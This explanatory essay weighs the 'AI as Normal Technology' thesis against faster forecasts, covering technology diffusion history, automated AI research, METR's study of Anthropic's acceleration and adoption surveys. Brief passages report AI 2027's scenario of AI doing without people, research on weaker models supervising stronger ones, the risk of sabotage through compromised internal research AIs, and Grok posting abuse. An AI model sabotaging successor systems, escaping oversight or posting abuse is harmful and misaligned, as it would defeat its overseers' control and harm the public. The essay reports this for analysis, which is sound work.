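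The tool's accuracy score was 63 percent, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, while Epic had reported 76 to 83 percent. The score is the chance that the tool rates a patient who develops sepsis as higher risk than one who does not, so guessing would score 50 percent. A follow-up described in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) used only data from before patients had received treatment or medical tests, and the tool did no better than guessing.

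Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to the data Epic used to develop the tool, which included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool had partly learned to detect that a doctor already suspected sepsis, so it looked accurate in testing but gave doctors little useful warning.

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care* reports that Epic objected to the first Michigan study. It also reports that 170 hospitals and care providers had adopted Epic's sepsis tool since 2017, and that the tool did not need a review by the US Food and Drug Administration. This complicates the argument for slow diffusion, because the tool clearly did worse in practice than in tests, yet hospitals adopted it before much of the independent scrutiny took place.

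Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence of slow adoption from a survey they helped carry out. It covered about 50 uses of risk prediction, including predictions about crime, insurance claims and child abuse. Most of the organisations still used decades-old statistical methods, usually simple regression on a few hand-picked variables. None used transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, since it is harder to foresee how a complex model will go wrong. Another possible reason is that newer methods predict people's lives only slightly better than regression does, so the organisations would gain little by switching.

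### What happened with electricity and steam

Early factories often drove every machine from one large steam engine through overhead shafts and belts. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and left everything else in place. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarises a 1990 paper in which the economic historian Paul David found that this swap brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory.

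Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay at about 40 years. DeLong draws on the same research in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* and puts it at nearly half a century. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports similar findings by economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. U.S. productivity grew by less than 1.5 percent a year for 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The pace doubled in 1915 and stayed high for a decade.

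Steam took even longer. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, cited in an article in the IMF's magazine (2025), found that Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. One reason was that people had to move into factories to work with it. Another was that industries using steam were at first a small part of the economy. If an industry that makes up 5 percent of an economy doubles its output over 20 years while everything else stays the same, the economy grows by only about a quarter of a percent a year, so an industry can change completely with little effect on national statistics.

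The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent but warns against relying on it too heavily. He points out that the productivity boom after the Second World War did not come from radical new technology, and that the later boom from information technology faded disappointingly early. His examples suggest that growth does not reliably follow invention after a fixed delay. There have also been only a few technologies this important, so the historical record supports expecting change to take decades but doesn't rule out faster change.

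Radiology offers a test over a shorter period, and with AI itself. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, urged hospitals to stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, a prediction he has since withdrawn. Writing in Prospect nine years later, Ethan Zuckerman reported that the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 percent more radiologists than in 2016. Narayanan says that radiologists don't seem to have kept their jobs because of any particular skill at which they still beat AI, and suggests that a job may be more than a collection of tasks. The Mayo Clinic's hiring shows that a hospital can adopt AI enthusiastically and still want more radiologists, but it can't show how AI affected demand for them, because hiring also depends on how many scans patients need.

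### The thesis as restated in September 2025

In the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor reduced their thesis to a claim about the causal chain between AI's capabilities and its effects on society. They expect those effects to be slow even if models improve quickly, so neither a breakthrough nor the disappointing launch of GPT-5 is evidence for or against their view.

Narayanan and Kapoor even consider GPT-5 a kind of success. Its main improvement for ordinary users was automatic switching between quick answers and slower reasoning, which led many more people to use the reasoning models. OpenAI has also sent engineers to work with the tractor maker John Deere and with farmers on tools for tasks such as giving personalised advice about pesticides. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that AI companies are coming to accept the slow work of building products and helping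 customers use them.

They add that AI often speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. Earlier software has already made many routine tasks quicker, and the remaining delays often come from regulation or some other outside constraint. In competitive fields, the gains can cancel out. If the lawyers on both sides of a case use AI to write twice as many motions, the judge has twice as much to read and neither client is better off.

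This economic half of the thesis is largely separate from the safety half, which holds that people can control AI without first solving alignment. Both halves assume that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it, but otherwise they rest on different arguments. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reader can consistently accept one and doubt the other. For example, someone could agree that most offices will change slowly and still worry about what one reckless user could do with a powerful model next year. The economic half has been more popular, especially with people who run AI strategy in various industries.

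### Is the thesis too obvious to be wrong?

Narayanan and Kapoor report that many readers find their thesis almost tautological. They take this as a good sign, since they meant to make a very weak claim. They think the claim is still worth stating because people who expect superintelligence reject it, and because opposed worldviews can each seem obvious to the people who hold them.

This reply supports the causal chain but not the timetable. Few people would deny that an invention has to become a product before it changes how people work. The AI 2027 team could accept all four stages and still expect superintelligent AI to get through them in a few years. In their story, it has to organise the building of robot factories before it can do without people, and it does so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of several decades also depends on the barriers staying in place as AI becomes more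 capable, and they might not.

Narayanan and Kapoor's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares AI agents, could help test the prediction that change will take decades. They want it to detect when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field, and they acknowledge that reaching such thresholds would test their claims about outside barriers much more severely. If agents passed the threshold in accounting, for example, and accountants' work changed completely within two years, the prediction would have failed in that field.

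### The dispute over "normal"

Dean Ball, who writes a newsletter on AI policy, objects in his essay *2023* that no general-purpose technology is normal. Each one has changed human life in its own way, and he expects AI to matter at least as much as most of its predecessors. But he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor would largely agree. He reads their "normal" as meaning that AI will follow the usual pattern of invention and diffusion, which is wild and unpredictable but open to human influence. He believes they are really arguing against the idea that a single AI system could change the world before anyone had time to respond. Zuckerman also sympathizes with the argument but is uneasy about the word "normal."

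Narayanan and Kapoor left out the "a" before "normal technology" because they mean AI in general, including whatever replaces language models. They want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, and they say they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones.

The label "normal" is harder to defend for the future that "AI as Normal Technology" describes. Narayanan predicts that generative AI will become part of most knowledge work and that most human tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it. He notes that the internet became part of most knowledge work over a few decades, which would have sounded crazy at the start. It devastated some professions, but most jobs survived with new tools, and its effect on productivity was small. He also points out that the Industrial Revolution redefined nearly all work. These comparisons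 make his prediction easier to believe, but few people who lived through the Industrial Revolution would have called it normal.

### Slow change can still be new

*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of the argument about diffusion. Its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the job market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but objects to what they conclude from this. AI could differ in kind from every earlier technology even if its effects arrive gradually, because slow adoption may reflect the institutions adopting AI more than AI itself.

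The author argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools for carrying out their ideas, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. Electricity would then be a poor guide to where AI leads, even if it were a good guide to the first 20 years. The author also warns that anyone who always expects the future to resemble the past would have to deny that any change could be larger than all previous ones.

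Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered the charge that they think nothing new can happen. They don't claim that progress will stop once AI has spread through the economy, and they say they don't know what would come next. They compare this to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when someone could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. But this doesn't explain why the early decades should follow the pace of earlier technologies if AI can do some of the work of adaptation itself. Factory owners needed decades to work out how to rearrange their machines around electric motors, but they had no AI to help them. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

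## Would automated AI research outrun the bottlenecks outside the lab?

Scott Alexander thinks automated AI research would outrun these bottlenecks. In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, he predicts that AI will begin improving itself recursively within two to ten years. He expects this to produce models so capable that most arguments about what AI can't do will stop mattering. He calls recursive self-improvement the two teams' "key point of disagreement" and notes that it was "something of a sideshow" in *AI as Normal Technology*.

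Narayanan and Kapoor don't think their overall conclusion depends on how much automation could speed up AI research. They say their argument holds "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", because the obstacles they describe lie outside the lab.

Their concession that self-improving AI would make them more likely to be wrong complicates this. Narayanan repeated a version of it in July 2026, in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In the transcript, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives self-improvement as an example of one. The history of electricity and steam shows how fast people adapted to machines that couldn't do research. If AI could do its own research, the framework might still hold, but that history would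 be much weaker evidence for it.

Alexander argues that AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else, because they are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. He says the resulting AI can then deal with obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. Automating research depends on whether a company can build such an AI in a lab, how much data it needs, whether it can find new ideas and whether it has enough chips.

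### Lab-built or taught by the world

The two sides later agreed to use the term "strong AGI" for AI that learns, adapts, works alone and coordinates at least as well as the best people, but faster and more cheaply. In AI 2027, a company builds something like this in near isolation. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, developers learn what to build next by watching people use what they have already built. In *Lab vs. Life*, Newman lists some of the knowledge a lab would lack without this feedback: firms' trade secrets, information restricted by privacy rules, and much that nobody has written down. For example, a hospital has no document explaining which surgeons want a phone call at night.

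Newman also suggests that someone with short timelines might reply that a lab can teach an AI to code without outside help. On this view, an AI that learns to manage very long coding projects may pick up general skills, such as planning, that carry over to other work. This is possible, but nobody knows how much those skills would help outside coding.

At first, AI 2027's forecast requires AI's abilities to extend only to AI research. An AI company's own researchers use AI in their work, so the company can see which suggestions they accept and which experiments succeed. This gives it feedback from real use in this occupation without waiting for the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore weakest for AI research, where AI 2027 begins, and much stronger for law, medicine and government.

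The argument that bottlenecks outside the lab would slow progress is strongest for knowledge about people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testing drugs or economic policies means experimenting on people and organisations, and that societies will not and should not allow such experiments to multiply quickly. Alexander answers that ChatGPT has a few hundred million conversations a day, and asks how efficiently an AI would have to learn to get something useful from them. An AI could probably learn a good deal from them about what people want and how they respond to advice. But if people who ask about a diet go on to lose weight, the conversations don't show whether the diet worked or those people were already determined to lose it. A company could give different users different answers and compare what they write afterwards, but it couldn't test a cancer drug that way.

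### The teenage driver

Alexander also disputes the lesson that Narayanan and Kapoor draw from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive within months, even with irregular practice, and some need only 10 to 20 hours. He argues that any natural minimum time for learning to drive must therefore be far below twenty years. Self-driving cars took longer because their software has poor data efficiency, meaning that it learns little from each example. In his view, a forecast of decade-long feedback loops assumes without justification that AI will never learn more efficiently than it does now, or at least never more efficiently than people.

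The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly a teenager learns to drive, since a new driver has already spent sixteen years watching how people, dogs and footballs move. Even so, it shows that learning to drive need not take twenty years. Alexander's team expects data efficiency to improve as companies get more chips and better algorithms, and as AI helps with the research.

Learning to drive is only part of the delay, because a company also has to show that its cars are safe. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, and a company wants 95 percent confidence that its cars do no worse. Even if its cars never kill anyone, they must drive about 300 million miles, because at the human rate the chance of going that far without a death is e⁻³, or about 5 percent. The same standard of proof would require the same distance however quickly the software learned to drive. Minor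 crashes and simulations can provide some evidence sooner. Teenagers get a licence after one short test because examiners know from long experience how people who pass it go on to drive, but they have no such experience with a new kind of AI.

Better data efficiency would therefore shorten the learning much more than the testing. AI research mostly avoids this problem, since a company can test a new training method without putting anyone on a road.

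It is less clear when AI will learn as efficiently as a teenager. *Takeoff Forecast* allowed that learning from fewer examples might take a scientific discovery. In his AI as Normal Technology keynote, Narayanan says that people improve the way they think about a problem while working on it, which is why they can sleep on it and return more efficient the next day, and that today's AI systems can't do this. Researchers study continual learning, or how to keep teaching a model after its main training, but Narayanan finds that they mostly try to stop the model from forgetting what it already knows. He presents this as a hypothesis that needs testing.

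### More research and new ideas

Another reason to doubt a runaway loop, according to *AI as Normal Technology*, is that more research may not mean more progress. The number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but researchers tend to herd around popular ideas. For decades they neglected neural networks, which now underlie nearly all of AI. The transformer has dominated for most of the past decade even though its limitations are well known. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more.

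Alexander accepts that conformity could hold AI research back, as it could any activity, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that the field is moving very fast. AI improved enormously while the transformer remained dominant, which supports him, since a field can evidently make rapid progress without replacing its central idea. The citation study also concerns human readers, who can't keep up with everything and may fall back on well-known papers. An AI could read every paper. But a company whose researchers are thousands of copies of one model might conform even more than people do.

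Narayanan made a more careful version of the argument in Seoul. He said that AI is much better at tasks whose results someone can verify, and that some kinds of AI progress are easy to verify. For example, anyone can time a model or measure how much computing power it uses. But researchers have no clear tests for creativity, even in people. He therefore expects early self-improvement to make models faster and cheaper, while creativity lags.

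In the AI as Normal Technology transcript, Narayanan points out that "recursive self-improvement" can refer to very different things. At one extreme, a model proposes many small changes to its own design, tests them automatically and keeps the ones that work. Narayanan calls this "glorified hyperparameter search", a more elaborate version of something computers have done for years. At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers worldwide, whose published ideas every AI company uses. A company that announced its AI had built its own successor could be describing either one.

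The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* notes that designing new algorithms seemed one of the jobs in AI research safer from automation until AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, started doing it. Algorithm design may have been less safe than it looked because a computer can often check whether a new algorithm is faster. The article also gives an example of work that may stay with people for longer, negotiating for access to a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised.

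Two experiments from 2026 fit Narayanan's distinction. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes one at Anthropic, in which AI agents worked on whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers made modest progress in about a week. The agents came close to solving the problem, but they worked for more than 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as the researchers if each person worked a forty-hour week. People had also chosen the problem, and researchers can measure success on it by how well the stronger model performs.

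The other experiment left more to judgement. Narayanan described the design in his keynote. Researchers give AI agents a few thousand dollars and a question that a human team has answered in a paper not yet published, so the agents can't look up the answer. The people who judge the agents' work have thought about the question for months. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies of this kind. The agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result.

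Two papers are a small sample, and people who have spent months on a question may undervalue an approach unlike their own. AI companies have since released stronger models. Still, the failures came after the engineering had succeeded, which is where Narayanan would expect them. The result matters less for AI 2027's first milestone, which requires only superhuman coding and leaves the choice of experiments to people, than for its later milestones, which require AI to have good research judgement.

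### How much faster AI research has become

AI companies adopted their own tools quickly, as Alexander expected. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's engineers were adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold gain in output. Anthropic warned that such figures probably overstate the real gain.

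In his keynote, Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, understanding it, testing it and maintaining it. If coding took no time and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so errors in the ratings could affect the whole trend. The index also measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. Claude might have taken over the easiest quarter of the work, which had not been limiting the company's progress.

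OpenAI announced in the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. OpenAI measured this itself, and people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no publicly known AI system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

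Anthropic had also reported in August that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less certain. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor of just under 2, which the company considered more likely too high than too low, though it thought a factor above 2 was plausible. METR, the nonprofit whose time-horizon tests AI 2027 relied on, read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators.

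METR then published the most detailed outside study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

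METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

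The result depends on the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

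The tasks in the index are also easy to verify, so it could show a doubling even if AI had improved much less at messier work. It therefore can't be used to answer Narayanan's objection about creativity. METR acknowledged this limitation, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also thought that progress between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

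METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only about a fifth without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. It gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. Infobae explains that employees put little effort into their answers, and that one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

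METR says Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything not already public, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster. He accepts that withholding it makes METR's work harder to check. He also says many of METR's conclusions match his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

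The blogger thezvi concludes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that full self-improvement could be less than a year away if the trend continues. But a doubling over one year doesn't show that the pace will double again. That depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to the next.

### When does a loop sustain itself?

Suppose an improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement r times as large. That one leads to another r² times as large, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

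1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the original improvement. At r = 0.5, the loop doubles the original gain and then fades. At r = 1 or more, the total has no limit, and progress sustains itself without any new push from people or chips.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates from public data that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the simple calculation above, which is not his, this would put r between 0.1 and 0.2, so the loop would add only 11 to 25 percent to the progress people made on their own. Cunningham and colleagues, also writing in September 2026, found that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

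METR's doubling doesn't necessarily contradict Naam and Cunningham. AI can have doubled the pace of research even if the next improvement in AI raises it only slightly, just as a farmer's first tractor might double the harvest while a slightly better one adds almost nothing. But both wrote before METR published its results, which included unreleased models that made the acceleration look larger. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. The AI Futures Project's own model from December 2025 was also fairly cautious on this point, since doublings sped up in only a minority of its simulations.

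A shortage of chips could stop the loop even if AI kept producing good ideas. METR found no significant limits on progress over the next twelve months from algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but Anthropic removed the supporting analysis. METR also said its view of these limits had changed several times during the study and that it was not confident in the conclusion.

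Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI but was giving his own views, thinks METR's result leaves out an important kind of computing power. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), he points out that AI agents need chips whenever they write code or design experiments, and that companies have enormously increased the supply of these chips too. If the acceleration depended on buying more chips for the agents, AI still did the work, but the company can repeat the gain only as fast as it can raise money and chip factories can deliver. Research would then already be limited by a bottleneck outside the lab.

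Ball also distinguishes "weak recursion", in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of itself, from "strong recursion", in which it plans and builds its successor on its own. Iron and railways are examples of weak recursion, since metalsmiths used iron tools to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. He considers METR's study good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost no evidence of the strong kind. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects people usually did the specifying.

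Strong recursion would also require AI systems that can work unattended for long periods. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically over that period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability included how consistently the models completed a task and whether they detected their own mistakes. Without a person working alongside it to catch its mistakes, an AI building its successor may pass them on.

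There may be no clear boundary between the two kinds of recursion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's role in research to grow gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, but argues in the AI Futures Project post that gradual, continuous change can still be dangerous. Ball thinks even weak recursion could make AI improve faster over the next year than it ever has.

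Some of the field's most senior researchers take the possibility of a much faster loop seriously. In September 2026, more than 20 of them, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, published a paper on a possible intelligence explosion. They report that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Pachocki and Clark can see evidence that the public can't, but their companies also benefit if people believe AI will soon be that powerful. A trend in project length also doesn't show whether AI can choose a project worth doing, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fell short at that.

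### What a lab cannot speed up

In Seoul, Narayanan said that even if a company achieved self-improvement within a year, he wouldn't lose much sleep over it. He argues that people conflate four different things: self-improvement, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. Reaching one does not guarantee the others. He compared them to the islands of Hawaii, which explorers can call by one name while planning a voyage but need to tell apart when they are about to land.

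Narayanan's main example is medicine, where many people expect a superintelligence to cure cancer. The hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. He agrees with people who say that AGI has already arrived, if they mean that today's AI could transform the economy once people overcome the obstacles to using it. He expects overcoming them to take a couple of decades whether or not the models improve, so he doesn't think any achievement in a lab could suddenly put everyone out of work.

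The medical example supports his timetable, but it also shows how much a better AI could change. Suppose one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds and each trial takes ten years. An AI that chose drugs well enough for half of them to succeed would produce five times as many treatments from the same number of trials, although the first would still take ten years to arrive. Alexander could also be right that AI would help with the paperwork and with finding patients, but doctors would still have to follow patients for five years to measure five-year survival.

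Alexander acknowledges that factories and robots present more barriers than office work, but he doesn't think those barriers are insurmountable. His scenario also depends less on the wider economy than Narayanan's examples suggest. The AI Futures Project post names AI companies, the government and the military as the users who matter most in AI 2027. None of them has to wait for a clinical trial, and the AI companies already use AI for research.

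This exposes a gap in the claim that AI's risks come mainly from deployment. A company that uses an AI for its own research has deployed it, even if no customer ever sees it. Sarma and colleagues warn that such systems already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the systems built after it. Slow adoption by hospitals and caution among regulators may delay AI's effects on medicine by decades, but they would not prevent sabotage inside an AI company.

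## Is AI spreading faster than earlier technologies did?

Generative AI, the kind that produces text or images on request, has gained users faster than personal computers or the internet did in the same time after their release. But most people who use it at work use it for only a small part of the week, and most executives have seen no effect on their firm's productivity. Both sides can therefore cite real data, and they disagree about the present as well as the future. Narayanan and Kapoor call the debate over how fast AI is spreading "surreal" in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter.

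### Adoption without permission

Alexander thinks Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, and that the boldest ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Much of their evidence came from tools like the sepsis predictor, which he dismisses in the AI Futures Project post as relics of the 2010s. A hospital's medical director had to sit through long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire specialists to install the tool and send doctors to training sessions, whereas a doctor today can open ChatGPT between patients without asking anyone.

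Alexander, a doctor himself, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He says this matches what he sees in the San Francisco Bay Area, where he and his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. For lawyers, he cites a 2024 study in which AI use rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. In a Stack Overflow survey, 62 percent of programmers already used AI to help them code. He thinks people took to chatbots easily because the systems are so general and, in some ways, so much like people. A lawyer who can brief a paralegal already knows roughly how to ask a chatbot for help, whereas hardly anyone could have installed a 2010s risk model.

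Companies, too, sometimes release AI products despite the risk of mistakes. Alexander recalls that the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took Grok down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. But Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted slow adoption for tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, and most questions to Grok are not tasks of that kind.

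Some of Alexander's percentages look high beside a representative survey of American workers. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that the share of workers using generative AI on the job ranged from 15 to 50 percent across broad occupational groups. These groups put lawyers with social workers and doctors with nurses, so both sets of numbers could be right. But Alexander's percentages could also be too high if professionals who answer surveys about AI are unusually interested in it.

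Alexander wrote that his figures were "the lowest they will ever be", and he seems to have been right about programmers. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 79 percent of software developers surveyed between August 2025 and May 2026 used generative AI at work. In 2024, 43 percent of all computing and mathematical workers did.

### Deployment is not diffusion

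Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the number of people who can use an AI capability measures only its deployment. To measure diffusion, researchers also need to know how many people actually use it, for how long and for what.

Their most striking example concerns "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after these models arrived in ChatGPT, less than 1 percent of its users used one on any given day. But use jumped after GPT-5 began switching models automatically, which complicates the example, because those users didn't need years to change their habits once they no longer had to pick a model from a menu.

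The American Medical Association reported that most doctors use AI, but its count includes software that transcribes dictated notes. About 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this a sensible use, since even an unreliable assistant can catch a mistake. They expect malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation to stop doctors from handing the decision to AI. The gap between this 12 percent and Alexander's 76 percent probably comes mostly from which doctors the researchers asked and how they worded the question, so neither number is safe to use alone.

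Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise a widely shared chart showing ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than earlier services, because those services faced obstacles to early growth. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use until people's friends had joined. Spotify was invitation-only at first, and Netflix charged a subscription for a small catalogue. The chart also stops after two months, when curious people had tried ChatGPT but few had had time to change how they worked. A year later, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. Threads, a social app that drew on Instagram's existing users, grew at least as fast at first and turned out to be "something of a dud".

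ChatGPT kept growing, with a reported 300 million-plus weekly users by December 2024, according to Bick and colleagues. A weekly count leaves out people who tried it once and never came back, but it doesn't distinguish between someone who asks for one recipe a week and a programmer who uses it all day.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI adoption feels faster than earlier waves. They first attributed this to people's tendency to overrate the change they are living through, but later came to prefer another explanation. In the 1990s, people who wanted the internet at home often had to wait until they could afford a computer, and meanwhile they practised using it at work or at a friend's house. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait has sped up diffusion only slightly, because people usually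 decide not to use the features.

### What 40 percent of adults meant in 2024

Both sides have cited the same survey. In the first version of their paper, from September 2024, Bick and colleagues found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor quoted these numbers in their essay, and Narayanan put them on a slide headed "Adoption happens at human speed".

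To estimate AI's effect on productivity, Bick and colleagues assumed that AI makes people 25 percent more productive while they are using it, the median result of five randomised experiments. If people use AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, labour productivity across the economy would rise by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. They warned that results from small experiments may not hold for the whole economy.

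A 25 percent rise in productivity, as assumed here, means that an hour's work takes 48 minutes, which saves a fifth of the time rather than a quarter. If AI did save a quarter of the time, productivity in those hours would rise by a third, and the range would be about 0.17 to 1.17 points.

In February 2025, two months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, Bick and colleagues replaced the assumption with users' own estimates of how many extra hours they would have needed without AI. Users reported saving 5.4 percent of their working time, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. Across all workers, including those who never use AI, the saving was 1.4 percent. It rose to 1.9 percent when the researchers gave more weight to higher earners, who use AI more, and fell to 1.1 percent when they allowed for the share of output that comes from capital.

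The essay's range was therefore already out of date and probably somewhat low. But even the newer figure is only a potential gain, since workers who finish early may not use the time they save to do more work.

The survey also allows a comparison with the personal computer, because its questions closely follow those of a 1984 government survey. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC went on sale, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job. In 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, 27 percent used generative AI for theirs. Outside work, AI spread faster than computers had. Bick and colleagues found that by May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 45 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, well above the share who used computers at about the same stage. They also found that 62 percent of adults under 65 used it at work or elsewhere.

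Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons ignore how much a computer cost and how many hours people used it. They are right about the cost, since most chatbots are free or cheap and run on devices that people already own. The 1984 survey didn't ask about hours, so it can't show whether early computer users spent more time on their computers than people now spend using AI. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also concludes that AI is spreading faster than most earlier technologies, but it points out that newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones, so some of AI's lead may be a continuation of that trend.

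### What the newer figures measure

AI use at work has continued to grow since 2024, mainly because more people use it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which draws on the same survey, the share of workers who had used generative AI for their job in the past week rose from 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent over roughly the same period, while the average user's weekly hours of AI use stayed about flat.

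In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming put the time that generative AI saves at 1.4 percent of all work hours in late 2024 and 2.2 percent in spring 2026. In a 40-hour week, that is an increase from 34 minutes to 52, averaged over users and non-users. These figures are workers' own estimates and don't show what people did with the time.

This series is so short that it fits either side's expectations. If the saving keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, as it has since late 2024, it would be about 7 percent after ten more years, the kind of gradual change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. If it instead keeps growing by about 54 percent every 18 months, as it did between those two readings, it would be about 38 percent by then.

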